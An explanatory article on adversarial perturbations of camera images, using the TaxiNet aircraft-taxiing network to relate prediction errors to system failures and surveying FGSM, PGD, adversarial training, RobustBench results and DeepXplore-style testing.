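# Adversarial perturbations of camera images, and how well they model real-world perception failure

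## From camera image to steering command

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input, computed to make the network's output badly wrong. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers use these perturbations to find a great many errors in the networks that cars, aircraft and robots use to navigate from camera images. It is much less clear whether those errors resemble the ones that fog, glare or a worn road marking would cause, or how many of them would end in a crash. The answers to both questions depend on how the vehicle converts camera images into steering.

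### Images, networks and gradients

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour camera records the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel as three numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A picture of 360 by 200 pixels is therefore a list of 216,000 numbers, and any change to it is a list of 216,000 additions and subtractions.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. It multiplies the incoming numbers by parameters, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear step, and repeats this layer after layer until only a few numbers remain. Engineers set the parameters by fitting the function to images for which they already know the right answer (the label), much as one fits a line to points on a chart.

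To fit a network, we need a measure of how wrong it is, called the loss. For a network that outputs a quantity such as a distance, a common loss is the squared difference between output and label, averaged over the images. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and everything else stayed the same. Training moves every parameter a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

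In a toy network with one pixel and one parameter, the output is the parameter times the pixel. If the pixel is 0.5, the parameter is 3 and the label is 2 metres, the output is 1.5 and the loss is (1.5 − 2)² = 0.25. The slope of the loss with respect to the parameter is 2 × (1.5 − 2) × 0.5 = −0.5, so a training step raises the parameter to lower the loss. The loss also has a slope with respect to the pixel, which is 2 × (1.5 − 2) × 3 = −3. If the parameter stays fixed and the pixel darkens from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.64. Most methods for computing adversarial perturbations use these slopes with respect to the pixels.

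### One image through TaxiNet

In a vehicle, the network is one stage in the driving system. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the traditional arrangement as four separate subsystems. Perception identifies what is where, prediction estimates how other road users will move, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Newer "end-to-end" systems use one learned function for the whole task, though many keep recognisable perception and prediction stages inside it.

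TaxiNet makes a good running example because its chain is much shorter. This experimental Boeing system uses a camera on the wing to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Several research groups have since built their own versions, so the name covers networks of very different sizes. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network of the same type with more than two million parameters. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer used a network with only 32 non-linear units in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020).

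In their version, the aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane, with a camera on its right wing. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to greyscale, divides it into 128 boxes and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each box. It then shifts all the values so that their mean is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is an 8 × 16 picture in which a person would struggle to recognise a runway, though the bright painted lines remain visible. From these 128 values, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the centreline.

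There is no other traffic to predict in this task, and the plan never changes, since the aircraft should always follow the line. Control is a single formula:

u = tan(−0.74 × estimated distance − 0.44 × estimated heading error)

Here u is the aircraft's turn rate in radians per second. The quantity inside the tangent is a steering angle in degrees, which is easy to miss. The formula comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021). A wheeled vehicle's turn rate is its speed divided by the distance between its front and back wheels, times the tangent of the steering angle. This aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and has 5 metres between its front and back wheels, so the first factor is 1 and the turn rate equals the tangent. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) shows the conversion from degrees explicitly.

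Distance is positive to the right of the centreline, and heading error is positive when the nose points further right. If the aircraft is 5 metres to the right, parallel to the line, and the network's estimates are perfect, the steering angle is −0.74 × 5 = −3.7 degrees, and the aircraft starts to turn left at about 3.7 degrees per second. As it turns, the heading term increasingly offsets the distance term, and the two cancel when the aircraft points 8.4 degrees towards the line. At that angle it closes on the line at 5 m/s × sin(8.4°), or about 0.7 metres per second. As the distance shrinks, so does the angle at which the terms cancel, and the aircraft eases onto the centreline. Its movement also changes the camera image, and therefore the network's next estimates of distance and heading error.

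The aircraft fails if it is ever 10 metres or more from the centreline, which is where the runway ends.

### Prediction error, component failure, system failure

People use "failure" for different events between the camera image and the steering command, and they often switch between these meanings when arguing about adversarial perturbations.

Prediction error is the difference between the network's output and the true value for one image. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define it for TaxiNet as the estimate minus the true value, separately for distance and heading. If the aircraft is 2 metres to the right and the network outputs 2.5, the prediction error is 0.5 metres. Every network makes some prediction error on nearly every image, and most of these errors don't matter.

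A component failure is a prediction error large enough to violate the perception network's specification, regardless of what the aircraft does next. This requires a written specification. Rober and colleagues, for instance, assume a fixed bound on their network's error on unperturbed images, to be checked after training, and their safety proof relies on it. Suppose the bound on distance error is 2 metres. If the aircraft is exactly on the centreline and the network outputs 6 metres for a single image, the component has failed, but the effect on the aircraft is slight. At ten images a second, the rate Rober and colleagues use, the steering angle is wrong by 4.4 degrees for a tenth of a second, and the aircraft turns by less than half a degree in that time. The next correct estimate starts to undo the turn.

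System failure is an unsafe outcome for the whole vehicle, here leaving the runway. The same 6-metre error can cause it when the aircraft is 9 metres to the right with its nose pointing 14 degrees outwards. With correct estimates, the controller only just keeps the aircraft on the runway. By the equations above, it drifts out to about 9.8 metres and comes back. If the network's distance estimate stays 6 metres too small, the aircraft turns too gently and crosses the edge in a little over a second. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) gives a similar example of a fast drone, for which the same prediction error can be far more dangerous near a wall than in an empty hallway.

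A system failure can occur without a component failure, as the controller's formula shows. If the network overstates the distance by a constant amount, the aircraft settles where the *estimate* is zero, which is the same amount to the left of the line. A constant error of 1.8 metres stays within a 2-metre specification but leaves the aircraft 1.8 metres off the centreline. Whether that counts as a system failure depends on the requirement. The runway edge is 10 metres away, but according to Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line. By that standard, the system has failed even though its perception network met its specification.

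### Open loop and closed loop

There are two ways to test such a system, and they measure different things. In an open-loop test, engineers run the network on stored images and compare its outputs with the labels. The outputs go nowhere: whatever the network computes for one image, the next image is already on the disk. The usual result is an average, such as the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |label − output|,

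taken over all n images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, give these averages for Boeing's network on 11,108 stored images: 1.185 metres for distance and 7.86 degrees for heading.

It is hard to know what to make of such figures on their own. Under the formula above, a constant heading error of one degree shifts the aircraft's resting position by about 0.6 metres. If the average errors were constant and pushed the same way, they would park the aircraft nearly 6 metres from the centreline. If they changed sign from one image to the next, they would mostly cancel, and the aircraft would wobble slightly around the line. Both cases have the same mean absolute error. (Păsăreanu and colleagues used a different controller, so this is an illustration of the problem and no estimate of how their system behaves.)

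In a closed-loop test, the network's output steers the vehicle, the movement changes the next image, and the test checks what happens to the vehicle. Fremont and colleagues ran TaxiNet in X-Plane for 30 seconds at a time, varying the starting position, clouds, rain and time of day, and recorded how far the aircraft strayed from the line. A closed-loop test can also show which component caused a failure. When Fremont and colleagues reran the failed cases with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met its requirement every time, which showed that the network had caused the failures and the controller worked correctly.

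The drawback of closed-loop simulation is the computing time. Chakraborty and Bansal needed about 6 seconds for each simulated run, and estimated that a run from every starting state on their grid would take more than two months. An open-loop test needs no simulator in the loop, which is a large part of its appeal.

So it matters how well open-loop tests predict closed-loop results. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared the two on three networks that compute a car's steering angle directly from camera images, using more than 700 driving scenarios and some 350 hours of simulation. Every large open-loop error corresponded to a severe safety violation in closed loop, but many closed-loop violations occurred without a large open-loop error, because small errors had added up over time. Their open-loop measure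 averages over a whole sequence of images, so a "large" error is a sustained one, and the finding is consistent with the harmless single bad image described above. They also looked for conditions under which the two kinds of test would reliably agree, and found none where agreement was more than 71% likely.

Later work on driving systems suggests that some open-loop measures predict closed-loop driving much better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published results for planners, the part of the system that outputs the intended path. Among seven planners, the one whose paths lay closest to a human driver's had the second-worst closed-loop driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, though the seven pairs in their table give a value closer to −0.14. Seven planners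 are too few to distinguish either value from chance. A newer open-loop score, which checks each planned path for collisions, for leaving the road and for progress along the route, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight planners. That is encouraging, but eight is still a small number, and a planned path is much closer to the vehicle's actual motion than a perception network's estimate is.

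Researchers usually test adversarial perturbations in open loop. They take a stored image, compute the change that most increases the network's loss, and record the prediction error. Chakraborty and Bansal observe that such work tends to find failures of the vision component but leave out their effect on the rest of the vehicle. Adversarial perturbations also differ from natural ones, whether or not the loop is closed. An optimiser searches for the most damaging change, whereas fog and low sun alter an image independently of the network's weak points. This leaves open what an engineer can conclude from an error found by optimisation about the errors the vehicle will meet in use.

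## What an adversarial perturbation is and how one is computed

To compute an adversarial perturbation, a researcher keeps the network's parameters fixed and uses an optimiser to adjust the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial perturbations in 2013, using classifiers, networks that output a category instead of a quantity. In one of their examples, which the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces, a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "ostrich" after a change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call any procedure that computes such a change an attack, even when nobody intends harm.

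### The definition

Let x be the image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), y the correct answer, θ the network's parameters and δ the perturbation, with one entry for each number in x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pose the problem as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S,

where L is the loss and S is the set of changes the researcher allows. Usually S contains every δ up to a fixed size ε, the perturbation budget, provided that x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

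Two norms are common measures of a perturbation's size. The maximum-change norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single number in the image. A budget of 8/255 in this norm allows every number to change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in either direction. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), measures the combined change, so under a fixed budget, a large change to one number leaves less for the others.

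The two scales are easy to confuse. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Under a Euclidean budget of 0.5, one number can change by half the brightness range, or all of them can change by about 2.3/255. Changing every number by the full 8/255 gives δ a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times that budget.

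The definition also assumes that y is still the correct answer after the change, but no step of the computation checks this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defend the assumption for very small budgets. An 8-bit image discards all differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Yet in their demonstration, changing each number by about one brightness step was enough to make GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, give a wrong answer.

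The usual budget of 8/255 is eight times larger, so the precision argument does not apply. Its use rests on a judgement that people would see the same thing in both images. Mądry and colleagues use the maximum-change norm as a stand-in for visual similarity and say that finding better stand-ins is an important direction for research. The assumption is false for large budgets. They point out that if every number may change by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover a label. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, so its attack must have been weak.

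### When the output is a quantity

A classifier is wrong when it outputs the wrong category. TaxiNet's estimates are nearly always slightly off, so "wrong" needs a threshold τ. The perturbation succeeds if

|f(x + δ) − y| > τ,

where f(x + δ) is the network's output for the changed image. The sensible source for τ is the component's specification, for instance the 2-metre bound used above. Without a threshold, a researcher can report a "successful" perturbation that moves the estimate by a centimetre.

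The output on the perturbed image should be compared with the true value y, and it helps to record the original output too. If the network already overstates the distance by 1.5 metres and δ adds another 0.6, the error is 2.1 metres and the component has failed, but the perturbation caused less than a third of the error.

The direction of the error also matters. In the earlier example of an aircraft 9 metres to the right of the centreline, a distance estimate 6 metres too small sent it off the runway, whereas an estimate 6 metres too large would have turned it back sooner. A researcher who cares about the vehicle will therefore push the output up and down in separate runs rather than simply maximise the squared error. The squared error also gives the optimiser no direction when the estimate is exactly right, because its slope with respect to a pixel is 2 × (f(x) − y) times the slope of f,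 and f(x) − y is then zero. In that case the optimiser has to start from a slightly altered image or work on the output directly.

### One gradient step

For very small changes, the loss behaves almost like a straight line in each pixel value:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th number in the image. Each term of the sum contains only one δᵢ, so we can maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise that number by the full ε, and if gᵢ is negative, to lower it by the full ε. Together these choices give

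δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL),

with ∇ₓL standing for the whole list of slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs a single gradient computation. Under the Euclidean norm, the same reasoning gives a δ that points along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

The toy network of the previous section had one pixel at 0.5, a loss of 0.25 and a slope of −3 with respect to the pixel. With a budget of 8/255, the method darkens the pixel to 0.469 and the loss rises to 0.353. The straight-line formula predicts 0.344. The difference comes from the curvature of the loss, which the method leaves out.

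### Why many faint changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the method's strength using a linear predictor, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314.

An attacker who knows the weights raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314 to the output, so changing all 3,072 inputs raises the output by 0.96.

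If the signs are instead chosen by coin toss, every input still changes the output by 0.000314, but about half of the changes are upward and half downward, so they mostly cancel. The output typically moves by 0.000314 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The two perturbations have the same size under either norm and would look equally faint, but the first moves the output about 55 times as far as the second.

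That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is larger for larger images. It would be about 465 for the 360 by 200 pixel colour picture in the previous section, but is only about 11 for TaxiNet's 128 greyscale boxes.

This is also why random noise is a poor substitute for an adversarial perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, of the same maximum size as the perturbations they later tested with. Under the fast gradient sign method these networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the digits, about as many as a network trained without any noise (89.4%). (Their budget was 0.25. That is tolerable for digits, which are essentially black ink on white, but would be enormous for a photograph.)

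They also argued that neural networks are vulnerable *because* they behave almost linearly. This part of the argument has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines networks made of many linear pieces joined together, and counts the pieces between an image and its perturbed version. It found several, and more in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions, whereas both images would lie on one piece if the linear explanation were right. Small changes can still add up to a large one, but the slopes at the original image are a poor guide to the slopes further out. Results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, are consistent with this. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the method caused error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets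 between 2 and 32 brightness steps. Making the budget sixteen times larger had almost no effect because a single long step overshoots.

### Many small steps

The remedy is to take short steps and recompute the slopes after each one. This is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.) Mądry and colleagues write one step as

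xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set. In full, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the slopes at the current image and move every number by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any number is now further than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearest allowed value.
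4. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the slope stays positive, four steps bring the value to 108. A fifth would make it 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If changes to the other pixels have made the slope negative by then, the fifth step lowers the value to 106. The one-step method would have gone straight to 108 and stopped. Under the Euclidean norm, the projection shrinks the whole of δ until its length is ε again.

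The extra steps find errors that a single step misses. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist perturbations, then attacked it with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst δ in the allowed set, because the loss can have many local maxima. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that no other method that uses only gradients will do much better, though they acknowledge that an isolated higher maximum could exist.

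### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round in 2013. They fixed the wrong answer they wanted and looked for the smallest δ that would produce it. Since a strict condition on the output is awkward to optimise, they minimised a weighted sum,

c × ‖δ‖₂ + L(θ, x + δ, t),

where t is the wrong label they were aiming for and c sets the balance between a small change and a convincing error. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, no single value of c guarantees success, so the search has to run repeatedly with different values. This made it slow. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) judges it almost unusable for training on large collections, where every image needs its own perturbation.

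A minimum-size attack is more informative than a fixed-budget attack because it gives a distance for each image instead of a yes or no, and those distances show how many images would fail at any budget. In the linear example, suppose the output is in metres and the specification allows an error of 2. Starting from a correct estimate, the smallest change to every input that breaks the specification is 2 / (3,072 × 0.01) = 0.065, or 16.6/255, so no attack with a budget of 8/255 can make this predictor fail. Real networks have no such formula, and a minimum-size attack on one only shows that the true minimum is no larger than the change it found.

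### What the attacker knows

Computing ∇ₓL requires the network's parameters, which the attacker has in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs.

A black-box attacker can still estimate the gradient by slightly changing the numbers in the image, one at a time, and measuring how the output changes. Each estimate takes about 3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 216,000 for the 360 by 200 picture. The attacker can also use random search, which repeatedly tries a change and keeps it if the loss goes up. Another option is to train a substitute network, compute the perturbation on it, and apply that perturbation to the real target. This transfer works because networks with different designs and training data often make errors on the same perturbed images.

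How well PGD works depends on the target network and on the network used to compute the perturbations. The resistant CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 87.3% accurate on unperturbed images. Seven-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0% when they computed the perturbations with the network's own parameters, to 64.2% when they used a separately trained copy, and only to 86.0% when they used a substitute trained in the ordinary way.

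These differences matter a great deal for security, but hardly at all to a manufacturer testing its own perception network. The manufacturer has the network's parameters, so it can use a white-box search, which finds more errors for the same effort.

### Where the concept ends

An adversarial perturbation has a stated limit and is optimised against a particular network. A synthetic corruption, such as computed fog at a set severity, is not optimised in this way and is the same whichever network receives the image. An out-of-distribution image, such as a snow-covered runway when all the training images were of dry ones, has no such limit. Its whole content differs from that of the training images, and it need not be close to any of them. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats perturbations and distribution shift as different problems, in separate parts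 of the book.

Researchers also use an optimiser to compute universal perturbations and visible patches. For a universal perturbation, they look for one δ that raises the average loss over many images, which is harder than finding a new δ for each image. A patch is limited in area instead of brightness. The optimiser can give the pixels inside a small region any value but can't change the rest. Both fit the general definition with a suitable S. People can also print patches and place them in a real scene, which introduces other difficulties.

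The usual budget excludes many changes that people would consider harmless. If a photograph of a runway is shifted sideways by one pixel, a person sees no difference, but pixels along the edge of a painted line switch between dark asphalt and white paint. Their values change by perhaps 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1, more than twenty times the usual budget. A researcher who wants to include such shifts can define S as all shifts of up to, say, three pixels, try each one and keep the worst. In TaxiNet's reduced picture of 8 × 16 boxes, however, a shift of one box is a sixteenth of the picture's width and is no longer harmless. An aircraft that recorded the shifted picture would have a different heading or position, so the correct answer would also be different.

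Rotating the picture raises the same difficulty. A slightly tilted cat is still a cat. If a stored runway image is tilted by three degrees, the tester has to decide what the tilt stands for. If the aircraft has rolled over a bump, its distance from the line is unchanged, but if the tilt is meant to imitate a turn, the label for heading must change as well. (Goodfellow and colleagues also mention "rotating x", but they mean turning the list of numbers as a vector in a space of thousands of dimensions, which does not look like a rotation at all.)

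Whether a shadow across the runway is an adversarial perturbation depends on how it was produced, not on the pixels alone. A shadow that a building happens to cast is a natural condition, but one whose position and darkness an optimiser chose to cause the largest error is an adversarial perturbation, with S as the set of possible shadows. The two images could be identical, and the network would then make the same error on both. How often to expect that error still differs, because the optimiser searched for that shadow, while the building might cast one like it once a year or never.

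Finally, a change might fool a person too. With a large enough budget, an optimiser could erase the centreline and draw a convincing new one 3 metres to the left. The network's estimate would then fit the altered picture but differ from the aircraft's true position, y, so the formula would count the change as a success. This would not be evidence of a defect in the network, because a pilot looking at the same picture would have made the same mistake. Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations within the larger Euclidean budgets they tried on handwritten digits could confuse a human reader.

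### Training against perturbations

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average, over all training images, of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Each training step runs PGD on a small batch of images with the current parameters, replaces the originals with the perturbed versions, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those. The next batch gets fresh perturbations, because the old ones were optimised against parameters that have since changed. With 7 PGD steps, each adjustment needs 7 extra gradient computations.

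Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with the one-step method. Their digit classifier's error rate on perturbed images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured it with the same one-step method. Mądry and colleagues later found that at large budgets, networks trained this way adapt to the narrow range of perturbations that one step produces and have no resistance to PGD. They also found that resistance requires a larger network. Some small networks they trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

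Knowing that the inner maximum is small for an image would guarantee that no allowed perturbation could cause a large loss on it. But PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbations, and a better attack can lower the measured value but not raise it.

### How defended classifiers stand in 2026

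Published defences have often failed under a better attack. The usual reason is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the slopes useless to the attacker but leaves the errors in place. To guard against this, AutoAttack, now the standard test, combines several attacks, including a random search that needs no slopes. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models, the accuracy came out lower in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

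The main public scoreboard is Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' *RobustBench* (2021). It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation of their own, since these tend to obstruct attacks without removing errors. Its robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which no known attack succeeds within the budget. The best entries are:

| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unperturbed images |
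|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum change 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), maximum change 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, maximum change 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

On the first of these, RobustBench lists the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% and an undefended network at 0%, although the undefended network classifies 94.78% of the unperturbed images correctly. Adversarial training has therefore helped a lot, but changes of at most 8/255 still cause the best network on the leaderboard to misclassify about a fifth of the images, which it otherwise gets right.

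Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024. At least one result published elsewhere is higher than the leaderboard's best. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 95.76% on unperturbed images. They tested only with AutoAttack, which is a reason for some caution, because scores on the leaderboard have dropped after further evaluation. One entry, built on an earlier defended network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% when evaluators computed perturbations on the earlier network and transferred them. Another fell from 75.28% to 73.10% and lost first place.

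Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. Where figures for exactly the same network design were available, the defended models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images at the 8/255 budget, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

All these figures are for classifiers, and RobustBench has no ranking for networks that estimate a distance or a steering angle. Each figure also applies only to the kind of image change it was measured on. RobustBench scores synthetic corruptions separately from adversarial perturbations, and one score can rise while the other falls. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with synthetic fog at its heaviest setting. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, and the three adversarially trained ones between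 22.0% and 38.8%. The researchers report that adversarial training does help on average across all types of synthetic corruption.

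## Finding perception errors with adversarial perturbations

Researchers have long used adversarial attacks to test neural networks. *RobOT* (2021) lists the fast gradient sign method and PGD among the attacks that several research groups had used to generate test images. These tests are appealing in large part because they need hardly any new labels.

### Testing without new labels

Scoring TaxiNet on a new runway image requires knowing where the aircraft was when the camera took the picture. An adversarial perturbation changes an existing image too little to alter the right answer, so the changed image keeps the original's label. One labelled photograph can therefore supply thousands of test cases, which avoids most of the labelling work.

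Engineers can even start from an image with no label and compare the network's two outputs with each other. If both outputs are within the specified error τ of the true value y, then

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ |f(x + δ) − y| + |y − f(x)| ≤ 2τ.

If the two outputs differ by more than 2τ, at least one of them therefore violates the specification, though the difference doesn't show which. With a 2-metre bound, for example, estimates of 1 metre and 5.5 metres for two nearly identical runway images can't both be acceptable, wherever the aircraft was.

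The comparison misses any error that the network makes equally on both images. If the aircraft is on the centreline and the network outputs 6 metres for both images, the difference is zero and the test passes. Without a label, the test only checks that the output is stable.

### The test, step by step

The first step is to choose images. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so 10,000 frames from one sunny taxi run may contain only a few distinct situations. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) addressed this in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, which tests a network that steers a small wheeled robot. They automatically grouped images by their visual features and the robot's forward and turning speeds, then kept one image from each group. They included the speeds because similar views can require different turns.

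The next step is to choose a perturbation budget that suits the purpose of the test. An engineer worried about slight sensor noise might allow each pixel to change by a few brightness steps. It helps to test several budgets and record the smallest one at which the network violates its specification.

The optimiser then searches for the worst change within the budget. A change fitted to one frame from a robot's camera may have no effect on the next, so Sohail and colleagues looked for universal perturbations.

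For each error, the tester saves the original image, the perturbation, the budget and both outputs, so that anyone can repeat the test. A single record shows that the component can fail on this image, but not how often such a failure would happen in use.

The raw number of errors is not very informative, so the next step is to group them by cause. A tester can slightly alter one image that causes an error and get a hundred more with the same fault. For example, if most of TaxiNet's large errors occurred on images with a bright line along the runway edge, the likely explanation would be a single defect that makes the network mistake that line for the centreline.

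Finally, the engineers retrain the network on the perturbed images with their correct labels and test it again. The second test needs newly computed perturbations, as in adversarial training. It should also include unaltered images and kinds of perturbation not used in the retraining, since fixing one kind of error can make another worse.

### DeepXplore and the search for disagreement

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential tool of this sort, finds likely errors without anyone having to label the images. It takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for images on which they disagree. If two networks steer left and a third steers right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

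For classifiers, the search starts from an image that all the networks assign to the same class c. It picks one network j at random and changes the image x to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ × fₙ(x),

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and the sum runs over all the networks except j. The first two terms keep the other networks at their original answer while they drive network j away from it. The search stops when the networks disagree.

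The last term is meant to make the test images more varied. Here fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron (one of the small units that make up a network) that no earlier test image has activated. Pei and colleagues defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output rises above a threshold for at least one test image. They modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests has run. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

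Unlike the attacks described so far, DeepXplore restricts the kind of change more than the size. It could brighten or darken the whole image uniformly, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens. Using only brightness changes and 2,000 starting images for each network, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 images that caused disagreements among three steering networks based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. In one example, a network correctly steered left on a road with a guardrail, but steered right when the picture was slightly darker. Pei and colleagues describe this as a crash into the guardrail, but they ran the networks only on stored images, not in a moving car.

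They also used majority votes to label images for retraining. Adding 100 of these images to the training data of three handwritten-digit classifiers improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding the same number of random or ordinary adversarial images.

Voting fails when all the networks make the same mistake, because then there is no disagreement to find. Pei and colleagues thought this unlikely for networks built and trained independently, but that seems optimistic. Perturbations often transfer between networks of different designs, so their errors are far from independent, and the three steering networks were all trained on the same driving data. The majority can also be wrong, in which case retraining teaches the one correct network the others' mistake.

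Neuron coverage has not worked well as a measure of when to stop testing. Pei and colleagues found that ten random images covered less than 34% of the neurons in every network they tried, at a threshold of 0.75. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and reports errors found after coverage had reached 100%. Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold.

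Later measures also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, criticise a 2023 measure based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If two test images produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two images that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score falls even though the engineers have tested more images. The measure's inventors proposed updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests.

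### What counts as an error

Most networks in a vehicle do more than assign one category to an image, and each kind of output needs its own definition of an error.

A detector draws boxes around objects and names what is in them. It can miss an object, name it wrongly, put its box in the wrong place or report an object that isn't there. Testers score the placement by dividing the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 by 40 pixels and one is shifted 10 pixels sideways from the other, the overlap is 1,200 pixels and the total is 2,000, so the score is 0.6. Testers commonly accept a score of 0.5 or more. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds by this standard.

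A segmentation network assigns a category, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. The simplest measure of error is the share of pixels that change category, but it doesn't account for how much each change matters for driving. In a 360 by 200 pixel picture, 1% of the pixels is 720. If these are scattered along the edge of the road, the error is probably harmless, but they could also form a block of about 27 by 27 pixels, which could be a whole pedestrian. A useful specification therefore has to define which categories matter, and where in the picture.

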